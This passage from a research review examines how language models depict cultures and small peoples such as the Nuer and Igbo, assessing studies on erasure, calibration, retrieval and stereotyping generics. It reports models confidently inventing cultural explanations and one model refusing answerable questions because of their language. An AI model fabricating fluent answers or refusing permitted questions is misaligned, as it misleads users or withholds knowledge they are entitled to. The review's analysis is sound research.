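Architecture made up 45% of the residents' labels on average and customs 14%, with every other category below 8%. The models spread their mentions much more evenly. GPT-4o and Claude matched the residents less well the further a country's culture was from that of the United States, while Gemini showed no clear trend. The team also calculated how much each model's share differed from the residents' for every category in every country. These differences had a correlation of about 0.97 between any two models, where 1 would be a perfect match. Van Liemt and colleagues concluded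 that the models share a "tourist gaze" learned from the same outsiders' web pages, and that switching to another model would therefore hardly help.

Their coding of the survey answers does not support this conclusion. Under the instructions in their appendix, the first model chooses one category for each survey answer, while the second lists every category it finds in a model's reply. Some of the paper's examples show survey answers with several labels, which leaves a little doubt about what the team did, but the percentages nearly remove it. Mexico had 302 respondents, and the 52.98% for architecture is 160 of them. The architecture figures for the other eight countries also correspond to whole numbers of respondents, as they would if each person received one label. A resident who mentioned a temple, a festival and a soup would therefore count once, while a model that wrote the same words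 would count three times. This difference was bound to make the models look more even-handed than the residents. The team had people check 258 of the labelled answers, and they judged 97% of the labels accurate, but an accurate label can still leave out other things the resident mentioned.

The shared errors have a similar explanation. To calculate an error, the team subtracted the residents' figure from the model's, so the same residents' figures are inside every model's errors. These will correlate even if the models have nothing else in common. Suppose that every model gives each category about 9% of its mentions, with unrelated random differences of about two percentage points. The residents' figures vary far more, with a standard deviation of about twelve points across categories, mostly because architecture is so high. The expected correlation between two models' errors is then

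$$r = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_m^2} = \frac{12^2}{12^2 + 2^2} \approx 0.97$$

where σ<sub>v</sub> is the spread of the residents' figures and σ<sub>m</sub> the random spread of each model's. This is the number that van Liemt and colleagues reported. The models may well share a bias, but a correlation between their own emphases, without the subtraction, would be better evidence of it.

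This baseline is also an odd basis for accusing the models of describing cultures as tourists would. The residents named the Eiffel Tower, the Colosseum and the Berlin Wall, and a model that spent half of every answer on landmarks would score as more authentic. The question may have encouraged such replies by mentioning artefacts first. Elsewhere in the survey, people chose from a list the three identities that mattered most to their culture. Religion or tradition came first with 48%, followed by family with 39%. Yet van Liemt and colleagues give religious rituals as an example of the exotic topics that models overdo. What residents call important evidently depends a good deal on how they are asked.

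The result about distance from the United States could still hold despite these problems, though it is based on nine countries and appears in only two of the three models. An even spread of topics fits worst where residents' labels are most concentrated, as in Japan, where architecture made up 56%, so the coding may have contributed to the trend. The team could easily check this by relabelling the survey answers with the instructions it used for the models.

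### Leaving people out

A model can also misrepresent a people by not mentioning them. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of erasure from media studies and divides it into simplification, where a culture appears only as a caricature, and omission, where it does not appear at all.

To test for simplification, researchers had PaLM, a 2022 Google model, write 2,500 descriptions of fifty cities, and paid raters marked the themes in each. Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on cultural themes were Western, while nine of the ten that scored lowest were in Africa or Asia. Seven of the ten that scored highest on economic themes were also in Africa or Asia. Scholars of journalism have described a similar pattern in Western reporting on Africa. The city results are some of the better evidence that a model can pick up outsiders'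 choice of subject even when each sentence it writes is true.

To see which places PaLM 2 leaves out, researchers asked it for travel advice 280 times, with requests such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Cities in Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the answers. The model never recommended anywhere in West, East or Central Africa, the Caribbean, Central Asia or the Pacific islands. London was its only suggestion in Northern Europe. It suggested South Asia mainly to people who wanted a spiritual journey. It rarely suggested African cities, and then mainly to people who wanted "authentic places".

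Qadri and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only one model and one API, and that raters may know little about the cities they judge. A harder problem is that recommending any one city leaves out nearly all the others. In *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) argued that before calling an omission erasure, researchers must specify what a better answer would be, what knowledge the answer should reflect and which past injustice the omission repeats. A better answer is difficult to specify here, because recommending 22 regions equally often would not suit someone who loves Renaissance painting. Still, it is hard to think of a reasonable standard that would justify leaving out West and East Africa entirely across seven interests, when Dakar has museums and Lalibela has churches cut from rock.

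Liu and colleagues also considered a model trained only on English. Its users might still expect it to reflect what people have written in other languages about their own traditions. By that standard, leaving out what Nuer people have written in Nuer could be erasure even if the model cannot read it.

The Brazilian tests came closer to covering small peoples. Instituto Alana (2026), a Brazilian non-profit, published an exploratory study of how chatbots handle simple tasks related to teaching Black and Indigenous history and culture, based on tests that the researcher Tarcízio Silva ran in September 2025. According to a summary from Instituto Alana, 29% of answers to requests for Indigenous artists from the North of Brazil said that the chatbot could not find any, as did 29% for the South and 26% for the Northeast. The North includes most of the Brazilian Amazon, and one of its artists, the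 Macuxi painter Jaider Esbell from Roraima, was among the best-known exhibitors at the 2021 São Paulo Biennial. *Que Brasil a IA conhece?* (Franco, 2026), a December 2026 news report apparently about the same study, adds that a chatbot confused an artist with a musician.

"I couldn't find any" may sometimes be the honest answer, and it is better than inventing a painter. But like a bare refusal, it can suggest to a pupil that no such artists exist. Whether 29% is high also depends on how often the same chatbots fail to find white artists from the same regions.

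### When a model makes it up

Studies so far have not settled whether a model's mistakes about a culture come from outsiders. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence. The Igbo are a people of southern Nigeria whose language has about 30 million speakers. The researchers used Igbo community sources to write 296 questions about topics such as kinship, food, funerals and proverbs, and native speakers checked each one. Each question has a multiple-choice version with four options and a version that asks the model to explain the answer in a few sentences.

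The researchers designed the wrong options to reveal particular misunderstandings. For instance, one proverb teaches that people share things first among the extended family and then within the household. One wrong option, which they call a Western default, turns this into a rule that everyone should get an equal individual portion.

The models were far better at recognising answers than at giving them. On a sample of 59 questions, asked in English, in Igbo and in a mixture, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, scored 97% on choosing the option and 26% on explanations. None of the others exceeded 4.5% on explanations. A person who asks a chatbot about an Igbo funeral doesn't supply four options, so the explanation scores are closer to what users of these models would have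 experienced.

When the researchers asked the models in English, an Igbo linguist classified 93% of the explanations as mainly invention and 4% as correct. Western defaults occurred but were the main fault in very few answers. The models were therefore mostly inventing fluent explanations and seldom repeating a missionary's or an anthropologist's version of Igbo custom, and a reader with no knowledge of the Igbo could not have told the difference. Adding an attribution to such an answer would not help and could do harm, because "according to early anthropologists" would falsely present an invention as a documented claim.

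The lowest figures may be too low, because a single linguist marked all the explanations, and a strict marker could have pushed many partly right answers out of the top grade. The linguist also gave every answer the same mark for accuracy as for depth, so the two scores don't provide separate evidence. Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the other models' explanations. It gave much higher marks for accuracy but agreed closely with the linguist about the quality of the language. The linguist is more likely to be right about Igbo custom, but a second Igbo marker is needed to show how much more accurate the linguist's marks are. The disagreement is also a reason for caution about *InsideOut* and *Cultural Authenticity*, in which models did nearly all the judging, especially where they judged content rather than tone.

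Asking in Igbo made little difference to most models' accuracy, though it often made their writing worse. Gemini was the exception, with its average accuracy score rising from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole exchange was in Igbo. This might be because Igbo people write most of the text available in Igbo, while outsiders write more of the text available in English. With 59 questions and one marker, this is only a suggestion, but researchers could easily test it in other languages.

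### A test for small peoples

Igbo speakers outnumber the Nuer by about fifteen to one, and the other studies deal with countries, large cities and American demographic groups. To find out whether models describe small peoples as outsiders do, researchers would need questions on which insider and outsider sources differ. A good one would be what matters most to people in Kahnawake. A model that talks about ritual and the ancient confederacy is following the older ethnographers, and one that talks about membership and Indian status is following Simpson. A model might also give an answer that appears in neither, and the Igbo results suggest counting such answers separately.

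A first study would need only a few dozen such questions about each of about ten peoples, including some who have published a lot about themselves and some who have published almost nothing. If Wang and colleagues' explanation is right, the share of outsiders' answers should rise with the share of the text about a people that outsiders wrote. Researchers could check this with models whose training text is public, by counting the passages that insiders and outsiders wrote about each people. They could then train a copy of the model further on insider sources and see whether its answers changed, which would be much better evidence of a cause than any comparison between countries.

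The researchers would also have to record separately whether each answer was true. A model that repeats Weiner on the Trobrianders' banana-leaf bundles, for instance, is following an outsider but isn't mistaken. At least two members of each people should mark the answers without knowing which came from a model, and the researchers should publish the disagreements instead of averaging the marks. The questions should be ones a student might ask, with no instruction to play a member of the group.

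Such a test needs the communities' permission, for the reasons Deloria gave, and it should not publish closed knowledge to find out whether models will reveal it. In the survey behind *Cultural Authenticity*, 24 of the 56 respondents in Cameroon thought that some aspects of their culture should never appear in generative AI. For some questions, there is no insider source to compare with. Before anyone could test a model on Nuer twins this way, somebody would have to ask Nuer people about them and write down who answered and when.

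## Can a model tell what it does not know, and does looking it up help?

Until somebody records what Nuer people say about twins, a model can answer the question honestly by recognising how little it knows and saying so, as the first view requires, or by looking for better sources and reporting whose they are, as the second and third views require. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly on large, well-documented cultures, and many models did badly even on those.

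### Confident and wrong

*MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately 21 models answered questions about local facts and how confident they were in their answers. Native speakers wrote 1,064 questions in eleven languages, including English, Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Malay. They drew on sources in those languages, such as encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news sites, forums and collections of folklore. The questions covered history, beliefs, customs, language and cultural symbols, and each had one short answer that should not change over time. The researchers asked every model each question five times in the question's original language, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. People checked 600 of its marks and agreed with 98% of them.

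In a separate calibration test, the models rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When they rated their confidence above 90, most were right only 20% to 50% of the time. Even GPT-5.2, the best calibrated, had an average gap of 34.1 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. Qwen3-Next's gap was 68.2 points.

The test probably makes models look somewhat worse than they are in ordinary use. The researchers tried draft questions on three models and reviewed those that the models answered correctly too often, sometimes replacing them. Favoring questions that models get wrong can make them look more overconfident. The researchers also told each model that it was a cultural expert with "encyclopedic knowledge", which may have raised its stated confidence, although they then warned it not to overstate what it knew.

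One figure is also hard to explain. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 67.9% of the answers right in the main test, so if it had stated complete confidence every time, its calibration error would have been about 32 points, but Chen and colleagues reported 39.1. The model must have done worse in the calibration test, or stated very low confidence in many correct answers. These problems are a reason not to rely on the exact figures, but they seem too small to explain gaps of 50 or 60 points. For instance, no Qwen model helped select the questions, yet Qwen3-Next had one of the widest gaps.

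The wrong answers would also have been hard for an outsider to spot. In 47% of them, the model gave a custom, belief or symbol close to the right one, such as a neighbouring ritual or a similar dish. In another 21%, it confused one historical event or period with another.

All eleven languages have many millions of speakers, and newspapers, universities and governments publish in them. Models generally scored higher where their training text was probably richer, so they should know less about a people like the Nuer than about the Thai or the Malays. Their confidence is harder to predict. The models that Uzor and colleagues tested on Igbo customs mostly made up fluent explanations, though an unfamiliar name might make a model more cautious.

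### The price of an "I don't know"

In the main test, models could decline to answer, and they differed greatly in how often they did.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9% | 29.6% | 2.6% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1% | 43.2% | 1.7% | 56.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 34.1% | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5% | 21.7% | 38.8% | 64.5% |

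Out of a hundred of these questions, GPT-5.5 would answer about 55 correctly and 43 incorrectly, with little to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.7 would give about half as many wrong answers, but also about 16 fewer right ones, and would leave 39 questions unanswered.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose that a right answer gains the reader one point, no answer gains nothing, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A hundred questions are then worth 55.1 − 43.2*c* points with GPT-5.5 and 39.5 − 21.7*c* with Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 scores higher when *c* is below about 0.73, as it is for a quiz player who loses nothing by guessing. Claude scores higher above that, including when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If *c* is more than about 1.8, the reader would do better to ask neither, and this could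 easily be the case for someone who wants to know how to behave at a funeral next week.

This calculation treats all abstentions as equal, but an abstention helps the reader only if the model would otherwise have been wrong. The newer version gave 8.6 fewer right answers and 12.4 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions than Claude Opus 4.6, so about six in ten of its extra abstentions replaced wrong answers. If it had abstained at random on questions the older model answered, the figure would have been about four in ten. The newer model was only slightly better than chance at choosing when to abstain.

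The scores for each language suggest a reason. Chen and colleagues ranked the models by a score, *F*, that balances the share of all questions a model gets right against the share it gets right when it answers. If a model abstains on a share *a* of the questions and is right with probability *r* when it answers, then

$$F = \frac{2r(1-a)}{2-a}$$

Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French and 67.3 in Portuguese but 16.9 in Thai and 11.3 in Chinese. The low scores are better explained by the model declining to answer than by a collapse in its cultural knowledge, which is how the researchers interpreted them. If the model was right about 64.5% of the time when it answered, whatever the language, then it declined about 90% of the Chinese questions, 85% of the Thai and 69% of the Russian, but hardly any of the French or Portuguese. Over all eleven languages, this comes to about 39%, almost exactly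 the abstention rate in the table.

The newer model's accuracy can't have been the same in every language, so these percentages are rough. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.9 in Chinese, and the newer model is unlikely to have lost most of what the older one knew. It probably declined questions because of their language, when it should have declined them because it did not know the answers. A model that similarly declined questions because they were about small peoples might refuse to say that the Nuer keep cattle, which is well established.

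### Newer models still guess

All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which still differ widely in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a "hallucination rate" for the newer models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not fully right, which also include partial answers and refusals. A model with a rate of 50% therefore gave wrong answers to half of the questions it did not get fully right, and those questions may be a small part of the whole test.

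Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, gave a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI's newest models were guessing slightly more than GPT-6 Astra. On an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, a large improvement on its predecessor's 92% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By the same formula, the rates on the MSQA questions would be 96% for GPT-5.5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7.

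Despite its restraint, Gemini 4 Carbon still answered 58% of the questions correctly. The 11% figure applies only to the other 42%, so under 5% of all its responses were wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Compared with Claude, Carbon would give a reader about seven fewer right answers per hundred questions and about thirteen fewer wrong ones.

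Artificial Analysis chose the questions for economic relevance, and they cover fields such as business, law, health and software, along with some humanities and social science. The results show that a leading model can decline to guess most of the time and still have extensive knowledge, but they leave open how the same models would handle questions about Nuer funerals. A model that says it does not know a clause in a tax code may still invent a mourning custom.

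Experiments on somewhat older models suggest why this is possible. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues gave four models 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured the probability that each model assigned to its choice. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, not answering. The models chose it more often when their earlier confidence had been low. Confidence had roughly ten times as much effect as the other factors the researchers considered, such as how easily the facts could be looked up.

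To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3. Pushing the activity towards the pattern found on high-confidence questions made the model abstain less, and pushing it the opposite way made the model abstain more. All four models also rated their confidence in words. These ratings helped predict when a model would abstain, but they were worse than the measured probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

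So models do have some internal sign of ignorance, and they use it when offered an alternative to answering. But the questions were about facts such as who won an engineering award in 2010, which a model has either learned or not. The Nuer twins are a different problem, because the sentence about birds is so common in print that the same signal would probably indicate confidence. The model lacks a second observer's account there and would have to look for one.

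### What a web search adds

Retrieval helped less than one might expect on the MSQA questions. Chen and colleagues gave several models web search results before they answered. GPT-5.2 and ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 Lite gained four or five percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed at 18.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored 39.0% in the main test, so the retrieval test was evidently harder and its scores can't be compared with the earlier ones.

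In a further comparison, search raised the score for questions in their original language from 21.1 to 25.9. Translating the questions into English without search raised it to 25.5, and adding search to the translation gave only 25.8. The gain from translation is surprising, because the researchers found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions. Translation may have helped the models use what they had already learned. Search should have supplied what they had not learned, but it raised the score only 0.4 points more than translation did.

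Chen and colleagues suggest two causes. Search engines may index local pages badly, so the right passage never reaches the model, or the model may receive the passage and fail to use it. The scores alone do not show which happened more often. The difference matters for thinly documented cultures, because improving how a model uses passages will not help if nobody has put the right passage online.

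Search has worked better on everyday facts about whole countries. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) compared a small Gemini model answering from memory with the same model using Google search. One multiple-choice question asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia. The model chose Real Madrid from memory, but with search it correctly chose "coffee", short for the Ethiopian Coffee sports club. Search raised the model's accuracy on questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%.

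The researchers also built a collection of cultural texts from four existing datasets. With it, the model's best score on Ethiopia was only 62.9%, partly because the collection lacked many of the facts. Even collections made for this purpose can favour familiar cultures. In two of the four datasets, about 19% and 25% of the entries concerned the United States.

The same search made the model worse at declining to guess. In a test of about 4,600 questions, a typical question described a person as "a fighter" and asked whether they were Albanian, Afghan, Filipino or Guyanese. One nationality in each list matched a stereotype, and the model could answer with a question mark if it was unsure. Only the question mark counted as correct, since nobody can infer a nationality from such a description. Without search, Gemini avoided the stereotypes far better than the two other models in the study,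 but with search it chose the stereotyped nationality much more often.

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues thought that web pages could make a stereotype look like a fact. The results count against the idea that any extra text makes a model more likely to answer, because Gemini did fairly well with the researchers' own collection, which also gave it extra text. The cause seems to be the web pages or the way the search system used them. Either way, a developer who adds search to improve a model's knowledge may undo some of its restraint.

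The gain in knowledge also did not carry over to writing. The researchers asked for stories set in ten countries, and nine people from each country rated how culturally informed the stories were. Search made no detectable difference to the ratings. Some of the search versions lost marks because they summarised a story when the prompt had asked for the story itself, so the comparison was not entirely fair. All three models were small and from around 2024. Larger models may use search results better, but they would still be limited to what is on the web.

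### Five pages, one notebook

For a people like the Nuer, a web search may mostly return more outsider text. Wang and colleagues described a problem with identity labels in training text that also affects search, because a query such as "Nuer beliefs about twins" contains the label. A Nuer woman writing about her twin brothers has little reason to use the word "Nuer", and she might call her people Nath or write in Nuer, so the search could easily miss what she wrote.

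Search engines also tend to favour pages that many others link to, which makes the standard account more likely to appear. The model might receive a teaching page, a blog post, an encyclopaedia entry and two student essays, all based on Evans-Pritchard. If it treats them as independent evidence, it will become far too confident. Suppose it starts with even odds that the claim is true, and that a page making the claim is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent pages would raise the odds to 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%. If all five copied one book, they should count as one page, giving a probability of 67%.

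A more careful search could avoid part of this. A model could search in a people's own language and under the name they use for themselves, look for authors and institutions by name, trace each page to its source, and count pages with the same source once. If everything it finds is by outsiders, it could tell the reader so. This should work well for the Mohawks of Kahnawake, because Audra Simpson and others have published a good deal, though a general search for "Iroquois culture" might miss their work. It might find nothing new about Nuer twins. Changing only the search language may also help little, since searching in the original language did no better than searching in English on the MSQA questions, at least with an ordinary search system.

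### Reading the ethnography itself

When a search finds the ethnography itself, or the user supplies it, the model still has to read it accurately. *Large Language Models Struggle with Ethnographic Text Annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. The texts came from the Human Relations Area Files, a large online library of ethnography. The models had to identify which of 115 features, such as dancing, purification or a painful ordeal, each ritual had, and the researchers compared their answers with an expert's.

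They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported features that were present with the share of present features that the model reported. Accuracy would have been misleading because most rituals lack most features, so a model that reported none would have been right about 84% of the time. The best F1 score was 0.41.

The best models scored above 0.6 on things that ethnographers usually state outright, such as whether a ritual was a funeral or involved dancing. They scored below 0.3 on things they had to infer, such as how emotionally aroused the participants were. A person would also find that hard, and nearly all the features had only one expert coder, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Two people independently coded each text for six further features, and they agreed almost perfectly about whether participants sang together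 but poorly about whether they made other movements together. The best model reached only 0.75 on singing, even though the right answer was usually clear.

The direction of the errors is worrying if we want a model to attribute claims. On those six features, the human coders rarely reported absent features and often missed ones that were present. Most of the models did the reverse. Across the larger set of features, they also reported more absent ones as the texts got longer. A model that reads a long chapter on sacrifice may therefore credit Evans-Pritchard with observations he never made. The attribution would make the error harder to detect, since the book is real and does discuss sacrifice.

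One of the seven models, Perplexity Sonar, could search the web, but the researchers did not give it the texts. It received only the name of the ritual, the culture, and the author, date and title of the ethnography, so its test measured what it could find. It had no overall advantage over the other models, and did significantly better on rituals from Europe than on those from anywhere else. Goodall and colleagues attribute this to richer online sources about Europe. The library requires a licence, so Sonar probably could not open most of the texts that the other models were given. Search engines cannot reach much of the ethnographic record for the same reason, although summaries of it are free.

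None of the seven models was a leading model of late 2026, and two were very small. The researchers also gave short definitions of the features, without the worked examples that a human coder might get in training. Current models would probably do better, and reporting what a paragraph says about twins is easier than rating a ritual on 115 features. But finding the right book does not guarantee that a model will read it correctly, so a developer who relies on retrieval should check the reading separately.

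### Whether readers notice a hedge

A well-chosen "probably" helps only if readers take notice of it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence and with whether the answers were right. People who saw the models' default explanations overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people even more confident but were no more accurate.

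The researchers then reworded the explanations to sound more doubtful when the model's internal confidence was lower. People's estimates moved closer to the model's confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So readers respond to hedges, and hedges help if they reflect how likely the model is to be right. Judging by MSQA, many models would first have to improve their own estimates, because they are wrong more than half the time when they say they are "over 90% sure".

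How a model words its doubt matters too. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of an imaginary AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects, which could have been due to chance. If this holds for questions about cultures, "I don't know how many Nuer still hold this view" should work better than "it is unclear how widely the view is held".

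A model can also misread the hedges in its sources. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) compared the numbers that people and ten models assigned to someone else's use of phrases like "probably" and "highly unlikely". Seven of the models gave numbers broadly like people's. But whether the statement was true affected the models' estimates of the speaker's certainty far more than it affected people's. A model that has read a claim many times may therefore treat a cautious source as a confident one, and could easily overlook the "appears" in Evans-Pritchard's sentence about sacrifice as a ransom.

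None of these experiments involved answers about a distant people, which most readers can't check against their own knowledge. They also tested hedges, and attributions may work differently. Naming Evans-Pritchard and describing his fieldwork makes an answer longer, and longer explanations made people more trusting even when they had no reason to be. Researchers could test this by showing people an answer about Nuer twins with and without those details, and asking how many independent observers they think it relies on. Readers who understood the attribution would answer that it relies on one.

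## When a general statement becomes a stereotype

Attributing the sentence "the Nuer believe that twins are birds" to Evans-Pritchard, or adding "probably" to it, changes how far a reader trusts it, but the sentence is still about a whole people. Under the first of the three views, a model may use such a sentence if it is probably true and the model says how sure it is. Under the second, it may repeat one only as somebody's generalisation. Under the third, it does better to report what particular Nuer have said, although members of a people also generalise about it, as the Kogui authorities did when they explained that their people never wrote their knowledge down.

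### What a generic leaves open

Linguists call a statement about a group a generic if it doesn't specify a quantity. "All tigers have stripes" is false if a single tiger has none, and "most tigers have stripes" is false if fewer than half do, but "tigers have stripes" has no such threshold. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* (Lazaridou-Chatzigoga, Katsos and Stockall, 2019) notes that the exceptions people allow range from none ("ants are insects") through about half ("ducks lay eggs") to about 99% ("sharks attack people"). Numbers alone don't determine which generics people accept. People accept "lions have manes" and reject "lions are male", though more lions are male than have manes.

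Generics are therefore hard to refute. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* (Beukeboom, 2025) gives the example of a boy who doesn't play with trucks. He disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks". Similarly, a Nuer man who never thought of his twin sister as a bird counts only as an exception to what "the Nuer believe", and so does the next man who says the same.

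This is a problem for the first view, because calibration requires claims that can turn out right or wrong. Suppose a model is 70% sure that the Nuer believe twins are birds, and a perfect survey then finds that a fifth of them do. Nobody could say whether the model was right. Attribution doesn't solve the problem, since "Evans-Pritchard reported that the Nuer believe twins are birds" contains the same generic.

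### Lorches and Zarpies

Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman showed in 2010 that people accept a generic statement on less evidence than they assume it implies. *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. One group of participants read sentences about invented animals, such as "Lorches have purple feathers", and estimated what percentage of lorches had them. The average answer was about 95%. Another group read that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had purple feathers and said whether the same generic was true. The researchers averaged the percentages at which each person said "true", and the average across people was about 70%.

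The 70% is an average of the levels at which people said "true", not the lowest level they would accept. Someone who said "true" at every level would score 50%, and someone who said it only from 50% upwards would score 70%. So a speaker might say that lorches have purple feathers because half of them do, and a listener would take it to mean that nearly all do. When the sentence began with "most", the average level people accepted was about equal to the average they inferred, so the scoring method doesn't explain the gap between the two for general statements.

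Cella and colleagues repeated the test with invented peoples. They gave 213 American adults 24 statements about either the animals or the human groups on an island, such as "Xs sleep under trees". The gap was about as large for people as for animals. This is surprising because, in a separate test without generics, participants expected members of a human group to vary more than members of an animal kind. Hearing a generic seems to have outweighed that sensible expectation.

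In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about an invented people called Zarpies, who differed in race, age and sex. Each page showed one Zarpie. Some participants heard generics, such as "Zarpies love to eat flowers", while others heard statements about the individual, such as "this Zarpie loves to eat flowers". *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025), a review of this and later experiments, reports that those who heard generics were more likely to think that Zarpies are born loving flowers, would love them wherever they grew up, and could not prefer crackers. The effect lasted at least several days. Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek also led some parents to think of Zarpies as a distinct kind of people, and those parents then used more generics when talking to their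 children about Zarpies.

A student in Ohio who asks a chatbot about the Nuer is in much the same position as those listeners. The student has probably never met a Nuer and learns about them from sentences with "the Nuer" as the subject. The listeners also saw pictures of sixteen visibly different Zarpies, which gave them some protection that the student lacks.

Psychologists disagree about how often generics make people think a trait is inborn. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged four to nine about another invented group. The youngest attributed the group's traits to upbringing, and the older children did so when the traits were cultural. Rhodes and colleagues accept that adults, too, infer that a trait is inborn from generics about biology but not from generics about social habits. So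 an adult who reads about twins and birds will probably assume that Nuer children learn the idea from their elders. But the experiments with lorches and islanders suggest that the adult will also assume that nearly every Nuer holds it, which is the more likely harm from a chatbot's answer.

Bluntly denying a generalization may not undo the harm. In one experiment that Rhodes and colleagues describe, children heard one speaker say "Zarpies have striped hair" and another reply "No they don't!" These children then thought of Zarpies as a natural kind more strongly than children who heard the reply "No, this Zarpie has striped hair". If adults react similarly, a model that corrects the saying about twins with "the Nuer do not believe this" would still suggest that the Nuer all think alike. "This comes from one anthropologist's report" would be a better correction.

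### Why odd customs spread

People also accept generics more readily when a trait sets a group apart. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, use a formula that Ryu and colleagues fitted to people's ratings of 64 familiar generics in 2022:

$$A = -1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C - 0.01PC$$

Here *A* is how acceptable people find the sentence, from −3 to +3, and *P* is the percentage of the group they expect to have the trait. *C*, also from −3 to +3, is how strongly the trait points to that group and no other.

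Suppose that a fifth of Nuer think twins are birds and hardly anyone else does, so that *P* is 20 and *C* is 2.5. The formula gives about 1.4, which means people would tend to accept the generic "Nuer think twins are birds". Now suppose that three-fifths of Nuer keep goats, as many of their neighbours also do, so that *P* is 60 and *C* is −1. The formula gives about zero, so the generic about goats is less acceptable even though the trait is more common. The formula explains only 55% of the variation in people's ratings, and most of the sentences it was based on were not about peoples. But if it is even roughly right for them, writers who never exaggerate will still produce a record full of oddities, because generics about the ordinary things Nuer share with their neighbours are less acceptable.

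Abassy and colleagues asked twelve models to rate the same sentences and 732 others. The models' ratings depended on how common and how distinctive a trait was, much as people's do, though less clearly. Whether a trait was dangerous or striking did not affect the ratings, although people are said to accept general statements about such traits on little evidence. The ratings depended most on whether a model judged the sentence to be factually true. That is little reassurance for the saying about twins, because a model has no independent means of checking it and its judgement probably rests on the many pages that repeat Evans-Pritchard.

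Models generalise about cultures in only some of their answers. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) collected 376,350 questions from Reddit forums about seven countries, including India, Turkey and the Philippines, and had three small open models answer them. Another model looked for claims that gave lasting traits to a whole group, and found them in at most 15% of any model's answers. The real share is probably lower, since two human checkers found such a claim in only 71% of a sample of flagged answers. However, many of the questions concerned relationships, health or careers. Someone asking about Nuer beliefs invites a general statement about a people, unlike someone asking for advice about a job in Delhi.

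Pawar and colleagues also recorded whether each answer sounded like an insider's, and found that this had little connection with how often it generalised. Developers who train a model to sound local should therefore not expect the generalisations to disappear.

Models often turn qualified scientific claims into generics when they summarise them, according to earlier findings cited in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's own experiment, 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, rated findings from medicine and psychology. Laypeople thought the generic versions applied more widely than most scientists did, and the models gave higher ratings still. Putting a finding in the past tense lowered its apparent breadth by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and made it very slightly more credible. Hedges such as "might" lowered its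 apparent breadth by 0.30 points but also made it less credible. The experiment included no ethnography, but its results suggest that replacing the ethnographic present with the past tense would narrow a claim with little or no loss of credibility.

### Writing about particular people

In "Writing Against Culture" (1991), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod, who had lived with Bedouin families in Egypt's Western Desert, argued that anthropologists should generalise much less. Her first reason was that the detached voice of generalisation puts the writer above the people described and sets them apart from the writer's own circle, since nobody talks about friends and relations that way. Her second was that generalising makes people look more alike, more consistent and less changed by time than they are. Wang and colleagues later measured a similar flattening in models' answers.

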